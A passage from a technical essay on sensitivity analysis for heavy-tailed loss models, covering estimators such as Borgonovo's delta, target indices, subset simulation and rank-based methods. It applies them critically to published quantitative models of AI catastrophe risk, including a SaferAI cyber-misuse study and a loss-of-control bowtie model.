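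No single bandwidth suits an output that spans several orders of magnitude. If an analyst runs model C, the product of three lognormal inputs, 10,000 times, the sample's standard deviation will typically be around 350 times the median loss. A common rule of thumb sets the bandwidth to 1.06 times the standard deviation divided by the fifth root of n, which here is about 60 times the median. More than 90% of the losses are smaller than that, so the density estimate blurs them into one hump and hides most of the differences between bins.

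A bandwidth narrow enough for ordinary losses is too narrow for the largest ones, which are so far apart that each becomes an isolated spike in the estimated density. When n runs are divided equally among M bins of an input, a large loss in one bin produces a spike M times as high in that bin's density as in the overall density, because it is one of n/M runs instead of one of n. Large losses outside the bin produce no spike in its density. The two densities therefore barely overlap in the tail, even for an irrelevant input, and the estimated delta is too high.

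Letting software choose a new bandwidth for each bin can make the estimates worse. Smaller samples get wider bandwidths, so the estimated density in a bin can extend beyond that of the whole sample, which the true density cannot do. Plischke and Borgonovo therefore use one bandwidth for all their kernel estimates.

This general difficulty has been called the "curse of sparsity", to distinguish it from the problem of having many inputs. Transformation invariance does not remove it, because the true delta is the same for a loss and its logarithm but the kernel estimates differ. An analyst can estimate delta from the log loss, which works well in model C because the log loss is normal. This is less reliable when some outputs are zero or the log output still has an awkward shape.

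### An estimator that counts runs

The method that Plischke and Borgonovo published in 2020 avoids densities by using only the order of the outputs. For a given input, the analyst sorts all the runs by output, from the smallest loss to the largest, and then takes each of the M bins in turn:

1. Mark each run with a 1 if its input value falls in the bin and a 0 if it does not.
2. At each position j in the sorted list, calculate the fraction of the bin's runs that have appeared so far and subtract j/n. The result is the gap between the bin's cumulative distribution and the overall one.
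3. Record the largest absolute gap, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and the highest gap minus the lowest, which is the Kuiper distance.
4. For delta, smooth the gaps with a moving average over 3M positions on either side. Find the highest point of each stretch where the smoothed gap is positive and the lowest point of each stretch where it is negative. Add up their absolute values.

The averages over all the bins are the estimates.

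For example, suppose there are eight runs and two bins, and the first bin contains the runs with the first, second, fourth and fifth smallest losses. The gap starts at 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.125 and is then 0.25, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper distances are both 0.375. If the largest loss were a billion instead of ten, none of these numbers would change.

Step 4 works because the gap rises wherever the bin's density is above the overall density, and the total variation distance is the sum of these rises. The gap starts and ends at zero, so if each positive stretch has one peak and each negative stretch has one trough, the peak heights and trough depths add up to that sum.

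Without smoothing, the gap would jump up at every run in the bin and drift down between those runs. Adding up hundreds of these small rises would give even an irrelevant input a large delta. On average, one output in M belongs to the bin, so a window of M positions is just wide enough to balance one jump against the drift. Plischke and Borgonovo found that a wider window worked better.

The smoothing makes changes in the tail harder to detect. With 32 bins, the window covers 193 positions, or nearly 2% of a sample of 10,000, so a change that affects only the largest 1% of losses is averaged with smaller losses. The method also keeps only one peak per stretch, so it can discard a real second peak as well as a false one.

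The calculation is fast because sorting n runs takes roughly n log n operations, whereas distance correlation and HSIC compare every pair of runs. In the standard implementation, a sample of 65,536 runs needs two tables of 4.3 billion entries each, and Plischke and Borgonovo had to stop at about 7,000 runs for these two measures in their first test.

### The Cauchy, Level E and lognormal tests

That first test used a well-behaved model of an aircraft wing's weight, with ten inputs. The new estimator had no advantage there. Every method ranked the most important inputs correctly with 512 runs, and the estimates settled by about 1,000 runs.

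The second was the Cauchy model from earlier, where delta and the Kuiper measure both equal 0.31 for X_1 and 0.46 for X_2. The new estimator reproduced this equality, but an earlier kernel-based estimator did not. The variance-based estimates had more numerical problems as the sample grew.

More runs cannot improve the variance-based estimates, because the output has no finite variance. The largest output contributes, on average, more than half of the sum of squares, regardless of the number of runs. When one output dominates this sum, the binned first-order index is about (M − 1)/n for every input, including the one that caused the large output, where M is the number of bins and n is the number of runs. With 32 bins and 65,536 runs, the index is about 0.0005.

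Level E is a standard test model of a hypothetical underground store for nuclear waste. It has 12 uncertain inputs and calculates the annual radiation dose to people far into the future. Plischke and Borgonovo analysed the dose after 300,000 years. The first-order indices converged slowly, which of two inputs ranked first depended on the measure, and the minor inputs separated clearly only with 8,192 runs or more.

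Taking logarithms of the dose solved the convergence problem but changed the ranking. A log transformation can change the true ranking only for measures that are not transformation-invariant, such as the first-order index. The treatment of zeros may matter too. Plischke and Borgonovo replaced zero doses with the smallest positive number the computer can represent, whose natural logarithm is below −700. If many runs give a zero dose, the variance of the log dose mostly reflects whether the dose was zero.

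The two main inputs, with and without logarithms, were the flow rate of a stream and the speed of water through the first layer of rock. A designer cannot change the stream, so research on it would reduce uncertainty about the dose without making the store safer. The speed of water depends on the rock around the store, so better data on that speed could help with the design.

The last test had 30,000 inputs, all standard lognormal. The output was their product, with the first ten inputs raised to the 32nd power. Some results were too large or too small for the computer to represent, so Plischke and Borgonovo replaced them with the largest or smallest number available. They used at most 65,536 runs, while a double loop with 100 values per input and 1,000 inner runs for each value would have needed 3 billion.

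Only the estimators built on cumulative distributions worked reliably on the original scale, but all the methods gave usable results on the log scale because the log output is a sum. The task was feasible because each of the ten important inputs accounts for about 2.5% of the variance of the log output and has a delta of about 0.05. At the largest sample size, sampling noise gives an irrelevant input a Kolmogorov–Smirnov score of about 0.02.

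Plischke and Borgonovo recommend calculating several measures and increasing the sample in stages until the estimates stop changing.

### Ten exceedances in 10,000 runs

Measures aimed at the tail need runs that exceed the threshold. If a loss exceeds it with probability p, a sample of n runs contains np exceedances on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error in the estimated probability is therefore about 1/√(np).

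| Probability of exceeding the threshold | Exceedances in 10,000 runs | Relative error | Runs for a 10% error | Runs for a 10% error in each of ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 32% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 1 million | 10 million |

With a 1-in-1,000 event and ten bins, each bin has about one exceedance. The estimated target index for an irrelevant input would average about 0.35, up from 0.24 with the five bins used earlier.

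The expected catastrophic loss is harder to estimate than the probability, because the sizes of the losses vary as well as their number. With 10,000 runs of model B, its relative error is about 52%, compared with 32% for the probability. If the severity had a tail index of 2 or less, the standard error would be infinite.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the inputs from a distribution that produces more large losses than the original, and corrects for this with weights. If f is the original density of the inputs and h is the new one, a run with inputs x has weight f(x)/h(x). The estimate of P(Y > t) is the sum of the weights of the runs with Y > t, divided by the total number of runs, n.

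In model B, the analyst could turn the switch on in half of the runs instead of one in 1,000. Each run with the switch on then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A sample of 10,000 runs contains about 5,000 catastrophes instead of ten, and the relative error in the probability of a catastrophe falls from 32% to about 1%.

In model A, the analyst could draw the Pareto input with a tail index of 1 instead of 2.5. The chance that the input exceeds 30 would rise from 1 in 4,900 to 1 in 30, and the weights would never exceed 2.5. A new distribution with a much lighter tail than the original would be dangerous, because very large values would be rare but have enormous weights.

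Both examples depend on knowing where the large losses come from. If a model has a second source of large losses that the new distribution rarely samples, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the results will show the error.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs less knowledge of the model. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes it as replacing one rare event with a series of nested, more frequent ones. With thresholds t_1 < t_2 < t,

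P(Y > t) = P(Y > t_1) × P(Y > t_2 | Y > t_1) × P(Y > t | Y > t_2)

If each factor is 0.1, the product is 0.001, but the analyst only ever has to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

The procedure starts with an ordinary sample and sets t_1 so that a tenth of the runs exceed it. It discards the rest and copies the remaining runs until the sample is back to its original size. It then proposes small random changes to each copy's inputs, and the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects each change so that the sample keeps the right distribution above t_1. The procedure repeats these steps with higher thresholds until it reaches t.

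Derennes and colleagues applied this method to the first stage of a space rocket, which falls into the ocean after separation. Failure, which has a probability of about 1.36 in 10,000, means that the stage lands too far from the predicted point. Their analysis took 193,520 model runs on average and ended with 5,000 failure points. The same number of ordinary runs would contain about 26 failures, and collecting 5,000 would take about 37 million runs.

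| Uncertain input | Delta | Target index | Conditional index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass direction at separation | 0.183 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Velocity at separation | 0.154 | 0.82 | 0.085 |
| Flight path angle at separation | 0.068 | 0.58 | 0.041 |
| Drag | 0.040 | 0.38 | 0.028 |
| Altitude at separation | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| Leftover propellant | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.016 |

Compass direction ranks first by delta and last by both tail indices. Its target index is 0.07 and velocity's is 0.82, a difference far larger than the standard deviation of about 0.05 across repeated analyses.

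Smaller differences are less reliable, because copies of the same survivor remain similar. When Derennes and colleagues analysed the model of a mass on two springs with about 52,000 runs, the stiffness of one spring had the highest conditional index, at 0.100 against 0.087 for the force of the load. With about 262,000 runs, the force ranked first, at 0.115 against 0.067. These figures are averages over 100 repetitions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, and the smaller analysis was probably biased.

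Subset simulation also works best when the inputs that produce moderately large losses are close to those that produce extreme ones. In model B, inputs that produce larger ordinary losses are no closer to turning the switch on. If the initial sample contains no catastrophe, the procedure will select larger and larger ordinary losses until a random change turns the switch on. Importance sampling works better when the analyst already knows about the switch.

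### Rank-based estimators

Rank-based estimators also use a single sample but do not need bins. *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, which first appeared in March 2020, adapted them from a correlation coefficient by Sourav Chatterjee. The analyst sorts the runs by the input and pairs each run with the next one in the list, joining the last to the first. The two runs in a pair have nearly the same value of that input but independent values of the others. The average product of their outputs therefore estimates E[E[Y|X_i]²], and

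S_i ≈ (average of Y_j · Y_next(j) − (mean of Y)²) / (sample variance of Y)

In *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a test on the Sobol' G function with six inputs and 700 runs gave a mean squared error of 0.001 for the first input's index. Pick-freeze had an error of 0.0096 with the same number of runs.

The version for the Cramér–von Mises index uses only ranks. If R_j is the rank of the output of the jth run in the sorted list,

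C_i ≈ 1 + 3/n − (3/n²) × (sum of |R_(j+1) − R_j|)

When the input determines the output smoothly, neighbouring runs have similar outputs, so the sum of their rank differences is small. When the input is irrelevant, neighbouring ranks differ by about n/3 on average, so the estimate is close to zero.

Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini (2026), in *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis*, analysed the error in both estimates. The random error in each shrinks like 1/√n and is approximately normal. Both estimates are also biased downward because neighbouring runs do not have exactly the same input value, but this bias becomes negligible if the output's conditional distribution does not vary too erratically with the input. They gave the first explicit formula for the size of the random error in the Cramér–von Mises estimate. Their assumptions are weaker than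 those of the earlier proof for the first-order index, which required a smooth model and gave an error formula that later needed correcting.

The theorem for the first-order index requires a bounded output, which excludes every uncapped Pareto loss. But the theorem for the Cramér–von Mises index requires only that the input and output have continuous distributions, so it covers even the Cauchy model.

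But an input that affects only the worst 1% of losses has a Cramér–von Mises index of at most 0.0003, as calculated earlier. The standard error for an irrelevant input is about 0.63/√n, or 0.006 with 10,000 runs. Reducing it to 0.0003 would take more than 4 million runs.

Related methods can estimate interactions. *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026) averages over several nearest neighbours instead of one. In a test with 1,000 runs and five neighbours, its estimates of two first-order indices and one two-input interaction closely followed the true values. Interaction estimates are useful because inputs such as severity in model B act almost entirely through an interaction, and because, as Portone and colleagues note, total indices need far more runs than first-order ones when the analyst has only a single sample. Chhaibi and colleagues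 warn that the bias grows with the number of inputs conditioned on at once.

### Bootstrap checks on a ranking

The most direct way to check a ranking with the bootstrap is to recalculate every input's score in each resample and count how often one input scores higher than another. This is better than checking whether the inputs' separate confidence intervals overlap, because errors that affect both scores cancel when they are compared within a resample.

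The bootstrap can also reduce the upward bias in estimates of delta. Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith (2013) used it this way in *Global sensitivity measures from given data*. If the original estimate is 0.10 and the resamples average 0.14, resampling has added 0.04. The original sampling probably added a similar amount, so the corrected estimate is 0.06.

For models with tens of thousands of inputs, resampling may take too long or need too much memory. For first-order indices, Portone and colleagues suggest instead using the negative estimates to gauge the noise, since a true index cannot be negative. They treat any estimate below four times the spread of the negative ones as indistinguishable from zero.

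This shortcut assumes that the noise is roughly symmetric, and a more skewed output needs more runs to meet that assumption. In tests, 1,000 runs were enough for an output with a skewness of 6.3, but a skewness of 20 needed 10,000 runs and one of 63 needed 100,000. A Pareto loss with a tail index of 3 or less has no finite skewness, so these results don't show how many runs it would need.

Resampling cannot add outcomes that the original sample lacks. If 1,000 runs of model B contain no catastrophe, no resample will either, and the intervals will wrongly show that the switch and the severity have no effect. The switch's true first-order index is 0.37, but if the runs contain exactly one catastrophe, about 37% of the resamples will omit it and put the index at zero. The others will put the index close to 1, because every catastrophe in them is a copy of the same run.

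## What the measures can show about estimates of AI catastrophe

Sensitivity analysis is hard to apply to models of AI catastrophe because the models multiply uncertain factors, their losses may be heavy-tailed, and nobody has records of the worst outcomes to check them against. At least one published study has still used Borgonovo's delta to rank the factors in such a model.

### Delta in a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks

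The study came out in December 2025 from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario,

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

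Murray and colleagues estimate the four factors at three levels of AI capability. The baseline assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI. The middle level represents the best systems of October 2025, and the highest represents an AI that can solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to answer as five different security professionals.

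Each run of the simulation picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Murray and colleagues calculated the delta of every factor in every scenario at every capability level. They found that no single factor explained the distribution of the loss, and inferred that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

Even if no single factor explains the distribution, one factor can matter far more than the others. Suppose four factors are independent and lognormal, and account for 76%, 14%, 5% and 5% of the variance of the log loss. Their deltas are about 0.47, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.07. None is close to 1, but the first factor matters far more than the rest. If each factor instead accounted for a quarter of the log variance, every delta would be about 0.185. Again no single factor would explain the distribution, but in this case all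 four would matter equally.

Delta also makes unequal factors look more alike. When contributions are small, delta grows roughly with the square root of a factor's share of log variance, so a factor with ten times another's share has only about three times the delta.

Correlation between the factors could bring the deltas even closer together. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so the value of a single factor can identify that expert. For example, if there are two experts, one might think attackers make 10 or 11 attempts a year and cause enormous harm, while the other thinks they make 12 or 13 and cause very little, so that their loss distributions do not overlap. The number of attempts then has a delta of at least 0.5 because it identifies the expert, even though the difference between 10 and 13 attempts hardly affects the loss. Any other factor that identifies the expert also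 has a delta of at least 0.5. Calculating the deltas separately for each expert would remove this effect.

A second ranking in the study uses Shapley values to divide the increase in expected loss due to AI among the factors. Because the model multiplies the factors together, a factor's contribution depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its mean with AI to its mean without AI. No factor was consistently the main cause of the increase, and attempts per attacker never ranked first. This ranking can differ completely from the ranking by delta. If every expert were certain that AI would triple the number of attackers, that factor could account for most of the increase while having a delta of zero.

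### Uncertainty about an average

The distribution that these deltas describe shows how uncertain the experts are about the *mean* annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year.

For example, suppose one kind of attack happens 1,000 times a year and costs $100,000 each time. Another has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion. Both cost $100 million a year on average. If the experts knew these figures exactly, the simulation would return $100 million in every run for both kinds of attack. But the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year is practically zero for the first and 1% for the second.

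The method comes from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The paper says the method can support claims about the probability that annual damages exceed a given amount, but its implementation supports claims about *expected* annual damages. To simulate actual years, an analyst would need a second loop inside the first. The outer loop would draw the experts' parameters, and the inner loop would draw the number of successful attacks in a year and the cost of each one. The paper lists this as a possible extension and leaves it out for simplicity.

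Delta can therefore help SaferAI decide which factor to research further to improve its estimate of the average, but it cannot show which factor would be responsible for a catastrophic year. A target index calculated from the same output would have the same limitation, because it would describe the chance that the average is above the threshold.

The estimated deltas may also be inaccurate, because Murray and colleagues estimated their densities with Gaussian kernels and a standard bandwidth rule, which can fail when outputs span orders of magnitude. Skewness is a concern here because the mean loss implied by the human experts' estimates with AI lies above the 75th percentile. Recalculating the deltas from the logarithm of the loss would be an easy way to check them, since taking the logarithm does not change their true values.

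To compare the tails of the human and simulated estimates, Murray and colleagues subtracted each distribution's median and divided by the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. The human distributions grew heavier-tailed as AI capability increased, while the simulated ones showed no clear pattern and were least uncertain at the middle capability level. Simulated experts came within 6% of the humans on average when estimating probabilities, but their estimates of quantities such as harm were often lower, by up to 70%. Eight of the nine scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts, so the rankings for those scenarios may not reflect the growth in the tail that the humans expected.

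### How a model can lose its tail before any ranking

"Heavier-tailed" is a relative term here. None of these distributions is heavy-tailed in the sense used for Pareto and lognormal losses, because each has a maximum.

The maximum comes from how the method converts judgments into distributions. An expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. For quantities such as harm, the method fits a PERT distribution, a smooth curve with a minimum a, a peak at m and a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6.

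The most skewed PERT curve for a quantity that cannot be negative has its minimum and its peak at zero. Its 95th percentile is about 3.5 times its median, and its maximum is 7.7 times its median. If an expert thinks the median harm from an attack is $10 million, any PERT curve with that median gives at most a 5% chance of harm above $35 million and no chance of harm above $77 million. Disagreement between experts and multiplying four factors both widen the overall distribution, but it still has a maximum.

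The methodology paper mentions lognormal distributions as an alternative for costs, but Murray and colleagues chose to keep one family of distributions throughout. They acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk when losses are fat-tailed. In the cyber study, they single out damage per attack as probably fat-tailed and recommend modelling it separately.

Chen and Wang's published tail indices for cyber losses, 0.6 to 0.7, imply an infinite mean. If harm per attack had such a tail, then by Breiman's lemma the product used to estimate annual loss would normally have the same tail index, and its mean would be infinite without a cap.

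Narrow ranges can distort the mean even when every distribution is bounded. A PERT distribution with a minimum of 1, a peak of 2 and a maximum of 40 has a mean of 8.2. If the peak, which represents the best guess, is raised to 3 and the maximum is lowered to 8, the mean falls to 3.5.

Something similar happened in the cyber study, where the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts, who predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers and gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had.

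A bowtie model of humans losing control of advanced AI, posted in June 2026, uses a severity scale that leaves out the tail. A bowtie diagram places an unwanted event in the centre, with its causes, called threats, on one side, its consequences on the other, and barriers along the paths. This model has six threats and six consequences. Its probabilities have triangular distributions, whose density rises linearly from zero at the minimum value to a peak, then falls linearly to zero at the maximum. After 1,000 iterations, the median probability of losing control by 2070 was 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

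The interval is narrow largely because the model draws its inputs independently, so high and low values cancel out. In the model's sensitivity analysis, moving the starting probabilities of all six threats together gave results from 8.2% to 17.9%. Even with every input at its maximum, the probability cannot exceed about 30%.

The severity scale runs from 1 to 10. Societal and economic breakdown scores 7, and a category that includes human extinction scores 10, which is less than one and a half times as much. If breakdown killed 10 million people and extinction killed 8 billion, extinction would kill 800 times as many. No sensitivity measure can recover that difference from the scores.

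Delta's transformation invariance does not apply here, because this model scores each consequence and then adds up the results. Replacing deaths with scores therefore changes the output itself, not just its scale.

The model's expected severity of 1.85 is also easy to misread. It has already been multiplied by the probability that humans lose control, but it is presented as the severity to expect *if* they do, which would suggest that mitigation usually works. Without multiplying by that probability, the central inputs give about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the model adds the scores of several consequences.

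### A loss process with no ceiling

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the compound Poisson process, a model that insurers use. Catastrophes occur at random with an average frequency λ, each causes a loss Z, and the total loss is the sum of these losses. The model sets no upper limit on Z, so one event can cause more loss than all the others combined.

For catastrophes that have never happened, they propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the frequency and average loss of each. The precedent is a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. A scenario with frequency λ and average loss ξ adds λξ to the expected loss. An analyst who ignores imagined events leaves out all of these amounts, and sensitivity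 measures do not reveal the omission because they can only rank what is already in the model.

An underwriter can calculate the expected loss from an event's average frequency, λ, and average cost, ξ, but cannot determine the probability of an extreme loss from these alone. Suppose an event happens twice a year on average and costs $3 million on average. If the cost is Pareto-distributed with a minimum of $1 million and a tail index of 1.5, the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year is about 1 in 16,000. If the cost is exponentially distributed, which Carpenter and colleagues give as a simple case, the chance is effectively zero. An agency that collects only λ and ξ cannot distinguish between these cases.

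The framework allows for heavy tails but doesn't assume them, and its conditions exclude some. It requires a finite mean, which rules out a tail index of 1 or less. It also requires a moment-generating function, which no heavy-tailed loss Z has in the usual sense, because the average of e^(sZ) is infinite for every positive s. Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless cite work on extreme losses as compatible with their approach, so they probably intend a weaker condition. Their formula for the error in the average loss also requires a finite variance, so it would fail at a tail index of 1.5.

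### When the output is a probability

Many estimates of AI catastrophe give only a probability, not the size of the loss. *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, treats catastrophe as the last step in a chain, puts a distribution on the probability of each step, and multiplies these together. The result is a distribution of probabilities, which cannot be heavy-tailed because a probability cannot exceed 1, but can be very skewed.

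If a catastrophe would cause a fixed loss L and has an uncertain probability p, the expected loss is E[p] × L, which depends on p only through its mean. A probability equally likely to be 1% or 19% gives the same expected loss as one known to be 10%.

The same holds for a chain of independent steps, because the mean of the product of their probabilities is the product of the means. Suppose there are six steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.95. Each step has a mean of 0.65, so the mean overall probability is 0.65^6, or 7.5%. The median is only 3.7%, and one run in 64 gives a probability of 74%. If every step had a probability of exactly 0.65, the overall probability would be 7.5% in every run. Spreading out the step probabilities halves the median without changing the expected loss, so the lower median is not evidence of a lower expected loss.

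Spread does affect other things:

- **The chance of being above a limit.** In the six-step example, there is an 11% chance that the overall probability is above 20%. Without the spread there is none. A regulator who sets a maximum tolerable risk would care about this.
- **The value of research.** Learning the probability of the first step moves the overall mean to either 4.1% or 11.0%. If a safeguard is worth its cost only when the risk is above 10%, this could change the decision.
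- **Repeated exposure.** Suppose ten projects share the same unknown accident probability. If it is exactly 10%, the chance of at least one accident is 65%. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the chance is 49%, although the expected number of accidents is one in both cases.

Correlation between the steps changes the mean overall probability. If the six steps are either all at 0.35 or all at 0.95, the mean is 37%, almost five times the independent figure, even though each step's distribution is unchanged. Correlation is a realistic concern because a system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption can rarely be justified. Modelling the dependence is laborious, since five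 parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45.

Variance and delta rank the steps by how uncertain they are, which is a poor guide to where to intervene. If experts all give a step a probability of 0.9, it scores zero on both measures. But with independent steps, halving the mean probability of any step halves the expected loss, so a step whose probability is undisputed could be the best place for a safeguard.

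Anyone reporting a delta also needs to state which output it is for, because the same input can have different deltas for different outputs. In the six-step example, each step has a delta of 0.16 for the overall probability and 0.035 for whether the catastrophe happens. Dividing the second delta by its ceiling gives a target index of 0.23.

### Two quantiles, three means

Models that include a loss usually rely on expert judgment for its size, and a few quantiles don't determine the tail of the loss distribution. For example, an expert might put the median harm from a successful attack at $10 million and the 95th percentile at $270 million, which leaves open how large the worst 5% of losses could be.

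A lognormal distribution can match both figures. The 95th percentile of a normal variable is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the standard deviation of the log harm is ln(27)/1.645, or about 2.0. The mean is 10 × e^(2.0), or about $74 million.

A Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index a can also match the median and 95th percentile. Its median is m × 2^(1/a) and its 95th percentile is m × 20^(1/a), so their ratio is 10^(1/a). Setting this ratio to 27 gives a = 0.70, and the median then gives m = $3.7 million. The mean is infinite because the tail index is below 1.

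The most skewed PERT curve with the same median cannot reach the expert's 95th percentile at all.

| Distribution with a median of $10 million | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT, as skewed as possible | $35 million | $58 million | $13 million |
| Lognormal | $270 million | $4.9 billion | $74 million |
| Pareto | $270 million | $73 billion | infinite |

Under the Pareto distribution, capping harm at $10 billion gives a mean of about $124 million, and capping it at $1 trillion gives a mean of about $524 million.

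The expert has given no reason to prefer the lognormal to the Pareto. Asking how likely harm is to exceed $10 billion could help, because the chance is about 1 in 3,500 under the lognormal and 1 in 250 under the Pareto. But Murray and colleagues warn in the cyber study that people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events intuitively, so the answer might be unreliable.

The choice of family is an important input to the model, but sensitivity analyses usually omit it because the analyst picks the family first and then ranks the quantities that vary within it. The resulting ranking can even move in the wrong direction. Harm can look less important in the Pareto version, where it makes the expected loss infinite, than in the lognormal version. The log harm has a variance of 4.0 in the lognormal version and about 2.0 in the Pareto version. If the other factors in a product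 have a combined log variance of 2, harm accounts for 67% of the total in the lognormal version and 51% in the Pareto version.

The analyst can include the choice of tail in the model as an input that switches between two versions. Suppose both versions follow the lognormal curve up to $270 million, and a coin flip decides whether harm above that point follows the lognormal or the Pareto. The versions differ only in how they distribute the last 5% of probability, so the switch has a delta of about 0.005, even though the lognormal version has a mean of $74 million and the Pareto version has no finite mean.

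A target index detects this. The Pareto version produces 93% of the losses above $10 billion, so at that threshold the switch has a target index of 0.43, out of a maximum of 0.5 for a fair coin flip. Measures aimed at the tail can therefore reveal a hidden assumption about the tail, but only if the analyst has included the alternatives in the model.

### What to report together

Any ranking should first state whether the output is the loss in a single year, the mean annual loss, or a probability. A model that may have a heavy tail also needs several measures, because each omits something a decision-maker might want.

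| Measure | What it tells the reader | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophic loss | how much of the risk lies above the threshold | the threshold, the cap and the tail family |
| Target index | which inputs affect whether a loss passes the threshold | results at several thresholds, and the number of runs above each |
| Conditional index | which inputs affect the size of a loss beyond the threshold | the same |
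| Elasticity of expected shortfall | how much a proportional change in an input would change the average of the worst losses | the level, and the cap if the mean is infinite |
| First-order and total indices | how much of the variance comes from single inputs and from interactions | whether they describe the loss or its logarithm |
| Delta | which inputs most change the whole distribution | the scores of dummy inputs |

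Delta belongs in the table even though it measures tail effects poorly, because comparing it with the target index shows whether ordinary and extreme losses have the same causes. A large difference between the two measures is worth reporting as a finding.

An analysis should vary the tail family, the cap and the correlation between factors, and report the main results under every setting. Averaging over the settings doesn't help when one of them has an infinite mean, because the average is then infinite too. If changing a setting changes the ranking, the analysis should show both rankings.

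An analysis of SaferAI's ransomware scenario could fit harm per attack with a lognormal and a capped Pareto as well as a PERT curve, simulate individual years, and report target indices at thresholds such as $1 billion alongside the deltas. It could start with the human experts' existing estimates. The extra work would be mostly computation, although the higher thresholds would require rare-event sampling.

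Models that produce only a probability need a shorter list: the mean, the distribution around it, the mean under at least one plausible pattern of correlation, and the effect on the mean of a proportional change in each step. In a simple chain, that effect is the same for every independent step, so the choice of where to intervene depends on how much it costs to lower each step's probability, not on the spread of the estimates.

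### No agreed state of the art

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods but does not define them. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

Researchers have not agreed on which model structure suits which risk. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks each rest on different assumptions about how harm comes about. It is also unclear how much detail helps, because a finer model needs more estimates, and participants doubted whether the available data could support them. Since any model covers only some of the possible scenarios, many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. That could be good enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator who wants assurance that the risk is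 below a limit needs an upper bound.

Methods for tail risk and dependence also need improvement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists this among its priorities for future research.

Participants in the workshop increasingly favoured using several models instead of searching for the best one. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement informative. It is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption. For example, ten models could produce the same ranking because they all use bounded distributions for harm, which have no heavy tail.

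Validation is the hardest problem, because the catastrophes have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute. They reason that an error in a parameter may matter less if large changes to it barely affect the result. If the parameters keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent.

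The first of these checks can mislead if it relies on an unsuitable measure. In the elicitation example, the choice of tail above $270 million has a delta of 0.005. An analyst who screened assumptions by delta would conclude that this one could safely be wrong, even though it determines whether the expected loss is finite.
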